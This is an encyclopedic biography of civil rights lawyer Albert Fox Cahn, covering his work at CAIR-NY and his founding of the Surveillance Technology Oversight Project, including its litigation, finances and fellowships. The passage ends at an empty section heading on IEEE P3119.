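# Albert Fox Cahn: civil rights lawyer and founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project

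## Legal training and work at CAIR-New York, to 2018

Albert Fox Cahn is an American lawyer and writer who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York non-profit that opposes state and local surveillance through lawsuits, legislation and public education. He started it in January 2019, ran it until October 2025 and now holds the limited post of founder in residence. Much of his work there targeted the surveillance tools of the New York City Police Department (NYPD). Before founding S.T.O.P., he practised at a corporate law firm and then spent a little over two years at a Muslim civil rights group, where he gradually came to focus on surveillance.

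### Education and corporate practice

Cahn earned a B.A. in politics and philosophy at Brandeis University in Massachusetts and a J.D., the standard American law degree, at Harvard Law School, where he graduated cum laude and was an editor of the Harvard Law & Policy Review. Two biographies, S.T.O.P.'s *Albert Fox Cahn, Esq.* and Just Security's *Albert Fox Cahn*, give these details but no years. In The Justice, the Brandeis student newspaper, Claire Moses identified him as "Albert Cahn '07", then senior representative to the Board of Trustees, and Justin Sulsky gave the same class year. A J.D. normally takes three years, and Cahn was writing for the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges by December 2013, so he almost certainly finished at Harvard between 2010 and 2013.

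Cahn was an associate at Weil, where his practice covered antitrust investigations, advice on mergers and acquisitions, and class actions, according to Just Security. The more recent biography from S.T.O.P. says he advised "Fortune 50 companies" on technology policy and consumer privacy as well as antitrust. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Cartel Watch* (2013), a client newsletter on price-fixing, confirms the antitrust work. It lists Cahn as a contributing author of an issue that covers topics including seat-belt makers' guilty pleas and Rabobank's fine for manipulating interest rates. A second publication, an alert of 27 March 2015, dealt with a settlement between New York sightseeing companies and federal and state authorities. Neither publication discusses privacy, though advice to corporate clients is seldom made public.

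Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs and lists Cahn as a fellow, says he spent two years in corporate law. That is possible, since the two Weil publications are fifteen months apart. But if he stayed at Weil until his next job began in October 2016, he was there for at least two years and nine months, and Ashoka's figure is too low.

### The job at CAIR-NY

CAIR-NY is the New York chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, which calls itself the largest Muslim civil liberties organisation in the United States. Its staff take reports of anti-Muslim incidents, press police and prosecutors to treat attacks as hate crimes, lobby officials and bring lawsuits. On 3 October 2016 CAIR-NY (2016) announced that it had hired Cahn as Director of Strategic Litigation and its first full-time attorney.

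Afaf Nasher, the chapter's executive director, attributed the new post to a spike in anti-Muslim incidents and a sharp rise in requests for help. In August, a gunman had killed a Queens imam and his associate. In another attack, a woman allegedly punched and kicked two Muslim women who were pushing strollers and tried to pull off their headscarves. Donald Trump won the presidential election five weeks after the announcement.

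By July 2017 Cahn was signing letters as Legal Director, and Just Security describes him as the first person to hold that title. During the first two years of the Trump presidency, he oversaw direct legal services for individuals, impact litigation, and government affairs work with the mayor, the City Council and the state legislature. The impact litigation consisted of lawsuits that might change a rule for everyone, such as the class action that CAIR-NY and a private firm filed in March 2018 over the NYPD's removal of religious head coverings for photographs.

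### The police and the "Glomar" reply

Cahn's main target in government was police secrecy, and he took up a case in which he was not counsel. In October 2012 Talib Abdur-Rashid, an imam, and Samir Hashmi, who was associated with a university student group, each asked the NYPD for any records of its surveillance or investigation of them. Press reports had described a programme of police surveillance of mosques, Muslim businesses and student groups. The two men made their requests under New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), which opens every government record to the public unless the agency shows that it fits a listed exemption, for instance because its release would interfere with a police investigation or endanger someone's life. Ordinarily an agency admits that it has the record and then argues about whether it must release it.

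The NYPD would not even confirm that it had the information, which it said would be exempt "if possessed by the NYPD". Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA had supposedly used to gather information about sunken Russian submarines. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted the CIA's argument that admitting it had records on the ship would reveal the agency's connection to it.

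Two trial judges split over the New York requests, and an appeals court sided with the police in 2016. The case was pending before the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, when Cahn wrote to Mayor Bill de Blasio on 3 July 2017. He argued in CAIR-NY's *Mayor de Blasio must end NYPD use of "Glomar Responses"* (2017) that a Glomar response might suit the CIA but was "utterly improper for a municipal police force". Most of the letter was political pressure. Cahn reminded de Blasio that he had criticised the NYPD's record on FOIL when he was Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog. He wrote that the mayor could stop the practice "with a single phone call" and that CAIR-NY would take silence as approval.

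Cahn also criticized de Blasio for choosing a former FBI official as the civilian representative that a court settlement required for police intelligence work, and for staying silent on the POST Act (Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act). The act was then a City Council bill that would require the NYPD to publish policies on its surveillance tools. That September, WNYC's *The NYPD Will Neither Confirm, Nor Deny, the Stories Behind This Story* (2017) reported that at least 14 recent requests had received a Glomar-style answer. Black Lives Matter activists were also fighting the practice by then.

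On 29 March 2018 the Court of Appeals upheld the NYPD's refusal to say whether it had files, in *Talib W. Abdur-Rashid v. New York City Police Department*. Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for four of the seven judges, reasoned that when someone asks whether the police are investigating a named person, just answering yes reveals the secret. She also reasoned that the police have to give everyone the same answer, because if they told people without files that no file existed, a refusal would reveal to everyone else that they had one. She relied on a 22-page affidavit from Thomas Galati, the NYPD's intelligence chief, who warned that people could combine the answers to many requests and work out where the department was focusing its counterterrorism effort.

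Judge Stein, in dissent, thought the choice belonged to the legislature. She wrote that FOIL limits how an agency may reply, and that the federal Glomar cases rest mostly on exemptions for classified material, which FOIL lacks.

In a statement released the same day (CAIR-NY, 2018), Cahn called the ruling "a blow for all New Yorkers who support government accountability". He said that it protected secrets the legislature had never meant to cover, that agencies across the state could abuse it, and that lawmakers in Albany now had to fix it. The first point is essentially the dissent's. The majority had rejected it because, in DiFiore's view, the legislature had already decided the question when it wrote the exemptions.

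His fear that the practice would spread was reasonable, but the majority had limited its ruling to requests aimed at a specific person or group in connection with an ongoing investigation, and had told judges to check each refusal on its facts. Those limits had some effect. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) later reported that, after protesters sued, trial judge Arlene Bluth rejected a Glomar reply to a request about police monitoring of protesters' phones and social media, and ordered the NYPD to respond in full.

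### The cancelled talk at Temple Emanu-El

Cahn is Jewish, and when CAIR-NY hired him it mentioned his long-standing efforts to improve relations between the city's Muslims and Jews. In June 2018, objections to his employer interfered with those efforts. A rabbi at Temple Emanu-El in New York had invited him to give the sermon at a Friday service on 8 June, and the temple's interfaith partners had named him keynote speaker at the iftar afterward, the meal that breaks the Ramadan fast. By Cahn's account, the rabbi withdrew both invitations to speak with less than two hours' notice, though he could still attend.

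He replied three days later with an open letter in The Forward, *I Was Barred From Speaking At My Temple Because I Work With Muslims*, which does not name the temple. He criticised what he called "safe solidarity", in which congregations pick uncontroversial partners from the other faith and avoid the prominent ones. He argued that this can do more harm than having no partners at all, because people come away believing that they have done their part. Real solidarity, he wrote, means "finding agreement with even those we find disagreeable". He asked what a temple would do in a crisis, when fear turns neighbours against each other, if it could not host a Jewish civil rights lawyer because he worked for the country's largest Muslim civil rights group.

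A Muslim critic of CAIR answered him in The Forward's *I’m A Muslim. CAIR Has No Place In A Synagogue*. The critic called Cahn's idealism admirable and granted that CAIR does valuable work when it defends the civil rights of all Muslims, but accused it of harassing Muslim reformers, disparaging them as "Uncle Toms" and going after people who raise subjects such as honour killings. The critic argued that a synagogue that treats CAIR as the voice of American Muslims helps to silence the moderates it should want to hear. The critic added that CAIR's treatment of other Muslims violates Cahn's own principle that solidarity requires conversation with disagreeable people.

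The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, alleges in *The Council on American Islamic Relations (CAIR)* that key CAIR leaders often use openly antisemitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric, and that some of them once worked with a now-defunct group that openly supported Hamas.

In his Forward article, Cahn defended his right to be heard but did not address the case against CAIR. His critic, also writing in The Forward, made that case at length but did not identify anything objectionable that Cahn himself had done or planned to say. A reader could accept the criticism of CAIR and still think two hours' notice was a poor way to treat a guest. Neither article includes the temple's explanation.

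### *Lazoja v. Nielsen*

The lawsuit closest to Cahn's later work arose from events at Newark airport, where Rejhane Lazoja, an American citizen from Staten Island who wears a hijab, landed from Zurich on the evening of 26 February 2018. The following is her sworn account as presented in *Plaintiff's Brief in Support of Motion for Return of Property* (Rehman, Cahn and Shenkman, 2018); no court made findings on it.

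A passport kiosk printed an X on her photograph, and an officer of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) sent her to a separate line. Officers asked about her travels, then took her to a small room and asked, among other things, whether she had ever been a refugee. She asked whether she needed a lawyer and whether they were questioning her because of her hijab. They told her she did not need to contact a lawyer. They took her iPhone, and three officers in turn asked her to unlock it. She refused each time. The phone held messages with lawyers at CAIR-NY and pictures of her without her hijab, which her faith forbids unrelated men to see. She left with a receipt marked "Sent to DHS Lab" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department).

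CBP returned the phone on 6 July, 130 days after taking it, though its own directive sets an ordinary limit of five days. On 9 July her lawyers asked whether CBP had copied the data, on what legal basis and for whom, and asked it to delete any copies. They got no answer and filed suit on 23 August. CAIR-NY (2018) told the press that CBP had "refused to destroy copies", which is a little stronger than the claim in the court papers. In those, the lawyers alleged that CBP had not answered and said they believed copies existed.

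Lazoja's lawyers filed a motion under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure instead of an ordinary suit for damages. The rule lets a person ask a court to order the return of property that federal agents have unlawfully seized, and the court treats the motion as a civil claim if the government has brought no criminal case. Once the owner shows that the property is hers, the government has to prove that she should not get it back. Damages would have compensated Lazoja for the intrusion but left the photographs on a government server. They were also hard to win, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Ziglar v. Abbasi* the year before had made it harder to sue federal officers over constitutional violations. Lazoja already had her phone back, but her lawyers argued that the copied data was property too. They cited *Doe v. United States*, a 2012 Florida case in which a judge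 had heard the same kind of motion about data copied at the border after the devices had been returned.

Rehman, Cahn and Shenkman argued that the seizure violated the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. The amendment usually requires a warrant, which a judge can issue only on finding probable cause, a solid factual reason to expect evidence of a crime. Border searches are a long-standing exception, but they argued that it should not extend to phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court had required a warrant to search the phone of a person under arrest, and in *Carpenter v. United States*, two months before the filing, it had extended strong protection to phone location records. The three also argued that a 130-day seizure was unreasonable even if the phone was lawfully seized at first, and that keeping or sharing its data was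 a further violation.

The precedents supporting Lazoja and her lawyers were weaker than their rhetoric suggested. Their best recent appeals decision on border searches of phones, *United States v. Kolsuz*, called for "some form of individualized suspicion" before a forensic search, which is well short of requiring a warrant. That standard would still have helped Lazoja, because CBP had never given any reason to suspect her.

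On 30 October 2018, before a judge had ruled on these claims, the parties filed an agreement to end the case. CAIR-NY (2018) announced that CBP would delete everything it had copied from the phone while admitting no wrongdoing. Lazoja got what she most wanted in under ten weeks, but the settlement bound only the parties and set no precedent. Her lawyers had also asked the court to declare CBP's policy unconstitutional and to forbid warrantless seizures of devices, and it did neither. CBP, which had searched 30,200 devices in fiscal year 2017, up from 19,051 the year before, could continue its searches as before. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled against Cahn's position for its region, upholding CBP's search policies in *Alasaad*. The Lazoja brief had quoted early rulings in that case with approval.

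CAIR-NY called the settlement "the first in the country to secure the deletion of illegally-seized data". Both the claim and the word "illegally" are CAIR-NY's own. Later in the same announcement, it wrote more cautiously that the case "appears to be" the first to obtain such a deletion through Rule 41(g). The Florida precedent shows that the legal route was not new, so only the result could have been a first. Cahn told the press that if CBP wanted to search phones, "I have a simple answer: get a warrant." He shares credit for the result with Jay Rehman of CAIR's New Jersey chapter, who signed the brief, and with his own colleague Carey Shenkman, who served with him as co-counsel.

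### Leaving CAIR-NY

Cahn left soon afterwards to found S.T.O.P. He has said he left because he had come to see warrantless surveillance as the main threat to his clients' liberty. CAIR-NY's list of his filings and articles from those years also includes pieces on diversity visas, the travel ban and Facebook's treatment of Rohingya accounts of genocide, but surveillance took up more of his work in 2018. Between March and October he attacked the Glomar ruling, published a call for the City Council to pass the POST Act and sued over Lazoja's phone. All three concerned an agency that collected information about people and would not tell them what it had.

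## Founding and running S.T.O.P., 2019 to 2025

Cahn founded S.T.O.P. to fill a gap in American privacy advocacy. The established groups had spent years fighting federal agencies over their surveillance powers, but few people watched what state and local police were buying. *S.T.O.P*, an early profile on the non-profit directory Idealist, says that the NYPD and other departments purchase "the same cutting-edge surveillance tools" as the federal government, and that things are "far worse" in New York State than at the federal level. S.T.O.P.'s *Launch Plan* set the goal of making the state a model of surveillance oversight for the rest of the country. Cahn started the group in the living room of his Brooklyn apartment, according to *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project*, by Brooklyn Org, one of its funders.

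### Growth and money

The Urban Justice Center, a New York charity that helps new advocacy groups get going, chose S.T.O.P. as one of five organisations for its 2019–2020 Social Justice Accelerator, according to Idealist's *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project*. In a comment that the center uses to promote the programme, Cahn credited it with taking S.T.O.P. quickly from a launch plan to international recognition.

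The usual figure for S.T.O.P.'s first-year budget, about $100,000, is its revenue. Tax data in Siviq's *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project Inc* show revenue of $104,309 for 2019 and expenses of $16,927, more than half of which went on insurance. Cahn worked full-time that year without pay from S.T.O.P. Later filings show that the organization's revenue was uneven.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
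|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $104,309 | $16,927 | $87,382 |
| 2020 | $451,721 | $254,188 | $284,915 |
| 2021 | $927,089 | $500,371 | $711,633 |
| 2022 | $437,146 | $773,275 | $375,504 |
| 2023 | $532,329 | $876,761 | $31,072 |
| 2024 | $1,600,778 | $977,849 | $701,034 |

Spending rose every year, but income did not. Over 2022 and 2023 S.T.O.P. spent about $680,000 more than it took in, and it ended 2023 with net assets worth less than two weeks of its costs. The recovery in 2024 came almost entirely from $1.01 million listed in the Siviq data as "program service revenue", up from $1,650 the year before. Donations and grants in 2024 came to $552,583, well short of expenses. Nearly all of the $1.01 million was still owed to S.T.O.P. at the end of December. A federal judge had approved lawyers' fees that November in *Clark v. City of New York*, a lawsuit Cahn had helped to file before S.T.O.P.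 existed, so the money is most likely S.T.O.P.'s share of those fees.

S.T.O.P. reportedly had 14 full-time staff by 2023. The staff list in its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) has nine people with ordinary staff titles (including Cahn and an accountant), a consultant, several fellows and advisers, and 19 interns. A count of 14 is possible if it includes some of the fellows or people who left during the year.

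### How S.T.O.P. works

S.T.O.P. can sue the country's largest police force with only a few staff lawyers because outside lawyers do much of the work for free. Its staff share each case with lawyers from large New York firms, and the client pays nothing. S.T.O.P. calls this model a "virtual law firm." According to its tax filings, an independent advisory board selects the lawsuits. S.T.O.P.'s *2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists Debevoise & Plimpton, Skadden, and Cahn's old firm, Weil, Gotshal & Manges, among the donors of free work. By the time of the 2023 report, the president of S.T.O.P.'s board worked at Weil.

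S.T.O.P.'s audited accounts for 2024 give a rough idea of what this help is worth. They include $996,472 of expenses that are not on its tax return, slightly more than S.T.O.P.'s total cash spending. Most of that sum is probably free legal work, because American non-profits leave donated services off the return. The firms also help with research. Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report* describes a joint study of local surveillance laws, which found that at least 15 jurisdictions had passed laws giving communities some control over police surveillance.

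S.T.O.P. drafts bills and recruits civil rights and neighbourhood groups to campaign for them. During the pandemic it joined a coalition supporting a state bill to keep contact-tracing data confidential and away from police and immigration authorities, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bill in December 2020. It also worked with legislators on a ban on "reverse search warrants", which let police find everyone whose phone was near a given place. The ban became part of a package of ten state bills that S.T.O.P. launched in January 2023 with support from nearly 40 groups. In an interview that autumn with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, S.T.O.P.'s advocacy manager still listed the package as upcoming work.

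S.T.O.P. sometimes drafts a law and later sues under it. It says it helped write a New York City law that requires businesses to warn customers when they collect biometric information, such as measurements of a face or palm. In 2023 it filed what it calls the first two lawsuits under that law, against Amazon and Starbucks, over technology that tracks shoppers in stores without checkouts. The suits later became one case in federal court in Washington State.

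S.T.O.P. uses records requests to gather evidence for its other work. In 2020 it went to court four times to get documents from city agencies. It won a case against the transit authority over facial recognition at the Times Square subway station, and it obtained some of the records that Upturn, another non-profit, had sought about the NYPD's tools for unlocking phones. Its suits also revealed that the NYPD had used facial recognition more than 22,000 times in three years. Law360 (2020) reported that in April 2020 S.T.O.P. asked lawyers and law students across the country to help file requests about police monitoring of social distancing. In the EFF interview, S.T.O.P. said it had found that in 2018 the NYPD signed a contract worth nearly $9 million with Voyager Labs, a company that collects social media data and claims to predict crimes from it.

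S.T.O.P. also trains people who are likely to be watched. By its own count, it held more than 70 events in 2020 and reached over 5,000 New Yorkers. It designed separate sessions for sex workers and for survivors of domestic violence in Muslim, Arab and South Asian communities. Local organisations that knew the languages and customs helped run them.

### The POST Act

Cahn had pressed for the POST Act while at CAIR-NY, and S.T.O.P. later wrote that it was founded in large part to get the act passed. The 2020 act requires the NYPD to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology. The police inspector general, who is part of the city's anti-corruption agency, the Department of Investigation, must audit those policies every year. The act doesn't ban any tool or let the City Council veto a purchase.

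Its supporters presented that weakness as a reason to pass it. In October 2019, S.T.O.P. and 69 other organisations wrote to the Council's speaker, Corey Johnson, calling the bill "modest" and pointing out that San Francisco and Oakland had gone much further and banned facial recognition outright. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published the letter as *Passage of POST Act, Int. No. 0487-2018* (2019). The other signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Legal Aid Society to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights.

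The NYPD opposed the bill, arguing that public descriptions of its tools would help criminals and terrorists evade them. *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* (Powelson, 2025) reports that the department has since made a similar argument in court, that disclosing its contracts would endanger the public by revealing how the police investigate. At a Council hearing in December 2019, the policing scholar Barry Friedman spoke largely in the bill's favour, calling it "essential to democratic accountability" (*Testimony of Barry Friedman*, 2019).

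By the time of the October letter, 27 of the Council's 51 members, a majority, had sponsored the bill, but the Council did not vote on it until June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. S.T.O.P. says that it led a coalition of more than 100 organisations to pass the act, "the first New York surveillance reform law in a generation". Its campaigning helped to build support, but the bill was older than S.T.O.P., and the timing suggests that the protests did more than any one group to bring it to a vote.

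S.T.O.P. and the inspector general have differed on the NYPD's compliance with the POST Act. S.T.O.P. argued in *Above the Law* (2021) that the NYPD fell far short of the reporting that other police departments do under similar laws. The inspector general's first review, in November 2022, was more favourable, finding that the NYPD "has largely complied", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. Even so, NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) criticised the NYPD for grouping related tools together in a way that limits public oversight. When one policy covers a group of tools, the department can add a new device to the group without writing a new policy for it.

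In the next review, from May 2024, the inspector general found that the NYPD had introduced five technologies in 2023 without issuing a new policy for any of them. They were a robot dog, a security robot, a GPS system for tracking vehicles, a mobile app for biometric checks and an augmented reality app. A third review that December looked at drones. According to amNewYork, it found that the published policy did not fully disclose what the drones could do, which included mapping and breaking glass.

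By spring 2025 the NYPD had agreed to most of the inspector general's recent recommendations, on surveillance and other matters, according to Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). S.T.O.P. and its allies had been asking the Council since 2023 to strengthen the act, and the Council amended it in 2025. The NYPD then revised its facial recognition policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), to comply.

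### The $3 billion in secret contracts

In 2021, S.T.O.P. and the Legal Aid Society reported $277 million in surveillance contracts. A year later they raised the total to "nearly $3 billion" (S.T.O.P., 2022), including more than $400 million for the Domain Awareness System, which gathers feeds from tens of thousands of cameras around the city. Government Technology also gives an estimated $3 billion, for contracts signed between March 2007 and October 2020. Ashoka rounds the estimate up, saying that the POST Act revealed more than $3 billion in secret surveillance contracts.

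The act played an indirect part in the release of the contracts, since it requires policies rather than contracts. The NYPD had bought the equipment through a "special expense" budget that kept the purchases out of public view, and the city comptroller ended that arrangement after the act passed. The Legal Aid Society then requested the contracts under FOIL. The NYPD refused, saying the search would take staff away from their regular duties. A trial judge ruled against the department in October 2023, and an appeals court did the same in February 2025.

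The NYPD handed over a first batch of 470 pages that August, out of some 165,000 it has to review, and blacked out some of the prices. The batch includes a record of a 2013 purchase of phone-tracking equipment and maintenance for over $1.2 million. At this pace, outsiders will wait years to check the $3 billion or work out how much of it was spent on surveillance tools. The Legal Aid Society deserves most of the credit for the documents, since it brought that case.

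### *Clark v. City of New York*

S.T.O.P.'s best-documented success in court began in March 2018, while Cahn was still at CAIR-NY. Two Muslim women, Jamilla Clark and Arwa Aziz, and the non-profit Turning Point for Women and Families sued the city because the NYPD had made the women take off their hijabs for arrest photographs. According to court documents described in CBS News' *New York City to pay $17.5 million to settle suit*, an officer photographed Clark while she wept and begged to cover herself again.

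According to S.T.O.P. (2019), the policy gave people with religious head coverings two options. They could uncover at central booking in front of officers and arrestees of the opposite sex, or ask to go to police headquarters, where an officer of their own sex would take the picture. Going to headquarters could add hours in custody, and men in the department and the courts could still look at a woman's photograph afterwards. The plaintiffs argued that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of religious exercise and a federal law that protects the religious practice of people in custody. The city replied that the policy balanced respect for religion with "the legitimate law enforcement need to take arrest photos" (Insurance Journal, *New York City to Pay $17.5M, End Ban on Religious Head Coverings*, 2024).

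The case moved slowly, and the first judge died in 2019. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Clark v. City of New York* describes the later proceedings. In September 2020, Judge Analisa Torres rejected most of the city's motion to dismiss the suit. Within weeks, the city agreed to change the NYPD's patrol guide in a settlement that also covered a related case, *Elsayed v. City of New York*. People under arrest may now keep a religious head covering on for the photograph, with limited exceptions, such as when it hides their features. In 2021, Torres let the claim for damages go forward as a class action.

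The lawyers announced a $17.5 million settlement on 5 April 2024, and Torres gave it final approval that November. It covered about 3,600 people whom the NYPD had photographed without their head coverings between March 2014 and August 2021. Each could expect between $7,824 and $13,125 per incident, depending on how many people claimed, according to JURIST's *New York City to pay $17.5M settlement to Muslim arrestees*. Those sums depended on most people not claiming. Paying all 3,600 even the lower amount would have cost over $28 million. *Clark et al v. City of New York proposed settlement agreement* (2024) therefore increased the fund if more than 40 per cent claimed, and returned money to the city if fewer than 20 per cent did.

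Torres (2024), in *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement*, approved $4,147,460 from the fund for the lawyers' fees and costs, and $35,000 each for Clark and Aziz. The city denied liability throughout, and no court ruled that the old policy was illegal.

Cahn shares credit for this result with a larger firm, Emery Celli Brinckerhoff & Abady, which brought the case with CAIR-NY. S.T.O.P. took over as co-counsel after Cahn moved there. Cahn entered the case on its first day, according to the docket, but Emery Celli's lawyers filed the complaint and the main brief opposing dismissal. The firm, since renamed, lists five of its own lawyers as representing the class alongside S.T.O.P. (ECBAWM, 2024).

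S.T.O.P. says it pursued a case about religious dress because arrest photographs go into the NYPD's facial recognition system. When detectives have a picture of an unknown suspect, the software compares it with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's policy. Anyone the police photograph after an arrest can therefore turn up in later searches, and an uncovered picture shows more of the head.

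When it announced the settlement, S.T.O.P. (2024) went further and said that the NYPD had forced people to undress to provide photographs for the database. The NYPD's policy supports the link between the photographs and the searches, but it does not show that facial recognition was the motive for the rule on head coverings. S.T.O.P. had also expected the 2020 settlement to limit the database. The Clearinghouse describes changes to how officers take the picture but mentions no restriction on what the NYPD does with it afterwards.

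### Protest records and the $44 million

In 2021, S.T.O.P. sued the NYPD on behalf of Amnesty International USA for records of how the police had used facial recognition on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. According to S.T.O.P., the NYPD had to start handing over documents in late 2023.

S.T.O.P. has also said that it won $44 million in settlements in 2024. Court papers confirm $17.5 million of that, if the total includes *Clark*. The most likely source for the bulk of the rest is a 2020 class action alleging that Thomson Reuters, the information company, sold the personal data of millions of Californians without their consent. A court certified the class in 2023, which raises the pressure on a defendant to settle. S.T.O.P. itself received only a small part of any such sum, since its total revenue for 2024 was $1.6 million. Its 2023 annual report had already listed the *Clark* settlement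 as a victory, so adding up its yearly results could count that settlement twice.

In 2026, S.T.O.P. launched a $500,000 campaign, which Cahn's successor, Michelle Dahl, announced in *Power Down Surveillance 2026 Newsletter*. S.T.O.P.'s aims that year include a ban on facial recognition in businesses open to the public, which it first got introduced as a City Council bill in April 2023.

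## Fellowships, university posts and the move to Cambridge

While he ran S.T.O.P., Cahn took on many outside affiliations, which his biographies tend to group under the word "fellow". TED, Ashoka and New Profit, which are independent of universities, support people who lead projects or organisations. His posts at New York University (NYU), Yale, Harvard, Howard and Cambridge are temporary fellowships or visiting positions for practitioners, not professorships.

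Few of the host institutions give start and end dates for Cahn's posts, so the best evidence is often a document showing that he held a post by a certain date. The 2026 biographies from S.T.O.P. and Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights show which posts he still counts as current.

| Host | Cahn's post | Evidence of date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelberg Center, NYU Law | Fellow | Held it in February 2020 | No longer listed |
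| TED | Fellow | Class of 2022 | Current |
| Ashoka | Fellow | Since July 2023 | Current |
| Information Law Institute, NYU Law | Practitioner in residence | Held it before October 2025 | Current |
| Information Society Project, Yale Law School | Visiting fellow | Held it while running S.T.O.P. | Past |
| Carr Center, Harvard Kennedy School | Technology and Human Rights Fellow | Ended before October 2025 | Past |
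| Centre of Governance and Human Rights and Pembroke College, Cambridge | Visiting scholar | From autumn 2025 | Current |
| New Profit | Fellow | None | Past |
| Howard Law School | Fellow | None | Past |
| Day One Project | Fellow | None | No longer listed |

### TED, Ashoka and New Profit

TED, the conference organisation, picks its fellows by open application. In its call for the 2022 class, which Chaikhana Media reposted as *TED2022 fellowship*, TED said the programme was "not an academic fellowship". Anyone over 18 could apply, and fellows received online training, a place at the conference and a talk of their own. The class had 20 members, including an exoplanet researcher and an Ethiopian choreographer.

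TED (2022) credited S.T.O.P. with making Covid contact tracing safe for all New York residents and with "stopping the use of facial recognition software in schools". The claim about schools was too strong, because New York had suspended the technology there in December 2020 but had not permanently banned it. Cahn was still calling on the state to keep it out of schools in articles from October 2022 and June 2024.

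Ashoka takes nominations and interviews candidates over several rounds, looking for people with a new idea that could spread. Its event notice, *Surveillance and Human Rights*, dates Cahn's fellowship to July 2023. He probably had some connection with Ashoka earlier, because biographies on the sites of the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the Federation of American Scientists link him to it but leave out TED, which suggests that he wrote them before 2022. Ashoka describes S.T.O.P.'s training as "a kind of playbook" for grassroots groups that could hardly get such expertise elsewhere. Its interview with him, *Defending privacy in the age of surveillance*, calls his approach "tempered" and mentions easy steps, such as making encryption a habit, alongside changes in the law.

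New Profit, which raises money from donors for non-profits and their leaders, is listed only among his past fellowships. The Day One Project, which helps outside experts turn ideas into proposals for the federal government, is no longer listed.

### The TED talk

Cahn spoke at TED's Vancouver conference in April 2022. His talk, *The shift we need to stop mass surveillance* (2022), lasts about six minutes and has had more than 526,000 views on TED's site. TED also released it on its podcast *TED Talks Daily* on 12 September 2022.

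Cahn wanted privacy campaigners, who often concentrate on what companies collect, to pay more attention to what the government does with that data. In an email to supporters, *S.T.O.P's TED Talk is Here!* (2022), he called for "legal firewalls" to "stop police and other agencies from using our information against us". Under such laws, a company might still know where a phone had been, but the police could not demand that information or use it in court.

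According to *The Shift We Need to Stop Mass Surveillance*, a machine-made summary of his examples on the note-taking app TwinMind, Cahn described two ways for the government to get location data. It can buy the data from advertisers, as the tax authorities had already done with millions of records. It can also use a geofence warrant, which starts from an area and a period of time instead of a suspect. The area can be as small as a room or as large as a city. Geofence warrants are one of the types of "reverse search warrants" that S.T.O.P. has tried to ban in New York.

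Cahn described a Virginia case in which police made Google hand over data on everyone near a crime scene, including people at a church. He also spoke of an Arizona man whom police wrongly arrested for a murder miles away because of a login to his Google account. In another case he described, location data tied a Florida man to a crime scene because the man had cycled around the neighbourhood.

The month before, a federal judge had ruled in *United States v. Chatrie* that the Virginia warrant was unconstitutional, and Cahn cited the ruling as a hopeful sign. But she let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The ruling is therefore also a good argument for Cahn's firewalls, since a law like the one he wanted would have kept the data out of court.

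His model was New York's 2020 law on contact-tracing data, which he called the first in the country to keep such data from the police. S.T.O.P. had campaigned for it with doctors, the NYCLU and neighbourhood organisers. Cahn concluded from this that state and local campaigns offer the best hope, because a local law needs a handful of committed activists rather than the millions of supporters a national law needs.

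Contact tracing was an easier case than geofence warrants, though. The data was new, health officials needed the public to trust them with it, and detectives did not yet depend on it. A New York ban on geofence warrants was only a proposal, and Cahn was still urging the state to adopt one in January 2024, although TwinMind lists the ban among the successes in the talk.

Even with more campaigning, the local strategy would still be limited, because a state law cannot stop federal agents from using federal warrants. A firewall against the police also doesn't protect anyone if a company leaks the data or sells it to a private buyer. But Cahn asks people in his email to look beyond "just" how companies collect information, so he was adding to limits on collection rather than replacing them.

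### University posts

Cahn's first known university post was as a fellow of NYU's Engelberg Center, which works on innovation law. NYU Law's *Intellectual Property Law* lists him with that title on a February 2020 panel, where he spoke to law students about public interest careers in technology, just over a year after he founded S.T.O.P. He later became practitioner in residence at the university's Information Law Institute, according to NYU Law, although Cambridge's biography calls him a fellow there. NYU Law's *People* lists Katherine Strandburg, a specialist in privacy law and innovation policy, as the institute's faculty director, and its other members include law professors and a cryptographer.

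According to his author page at The Daily Beast, Cahn was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which studies how law and new information technology affect each other. He was also a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, which takes yearly cohorts of fellows to work on how technological change affects human rights. The theme of the center's 2024–25 programme, "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy", is close to Cahn's own subject, though he may have belonged to a different cohort.

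Cahn's biographies differ on when his Harvard and Yale posts ended. An undated S.T.O.P. biography that calls him founder in residence lists both as current. But Harvard Kennedy School had already described him as a former fellow in its notes to a podcast interview from when he was still S.T.O.P.'s executive director. Harvard is the better authority on its own fellows, and S.T.O.P.'s 2026 biography lists both posts as past. Cambridge's biography also lists a past fellowship at Howard Law School, but S.T.O.P.'s does not.

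Cahn held the NYU, Yale and Harvard posts while running S.T.O.P., so they were presumably part-time. He has also lectured at Columbia and Dartmouth.

### IEEE P3119 and other committees

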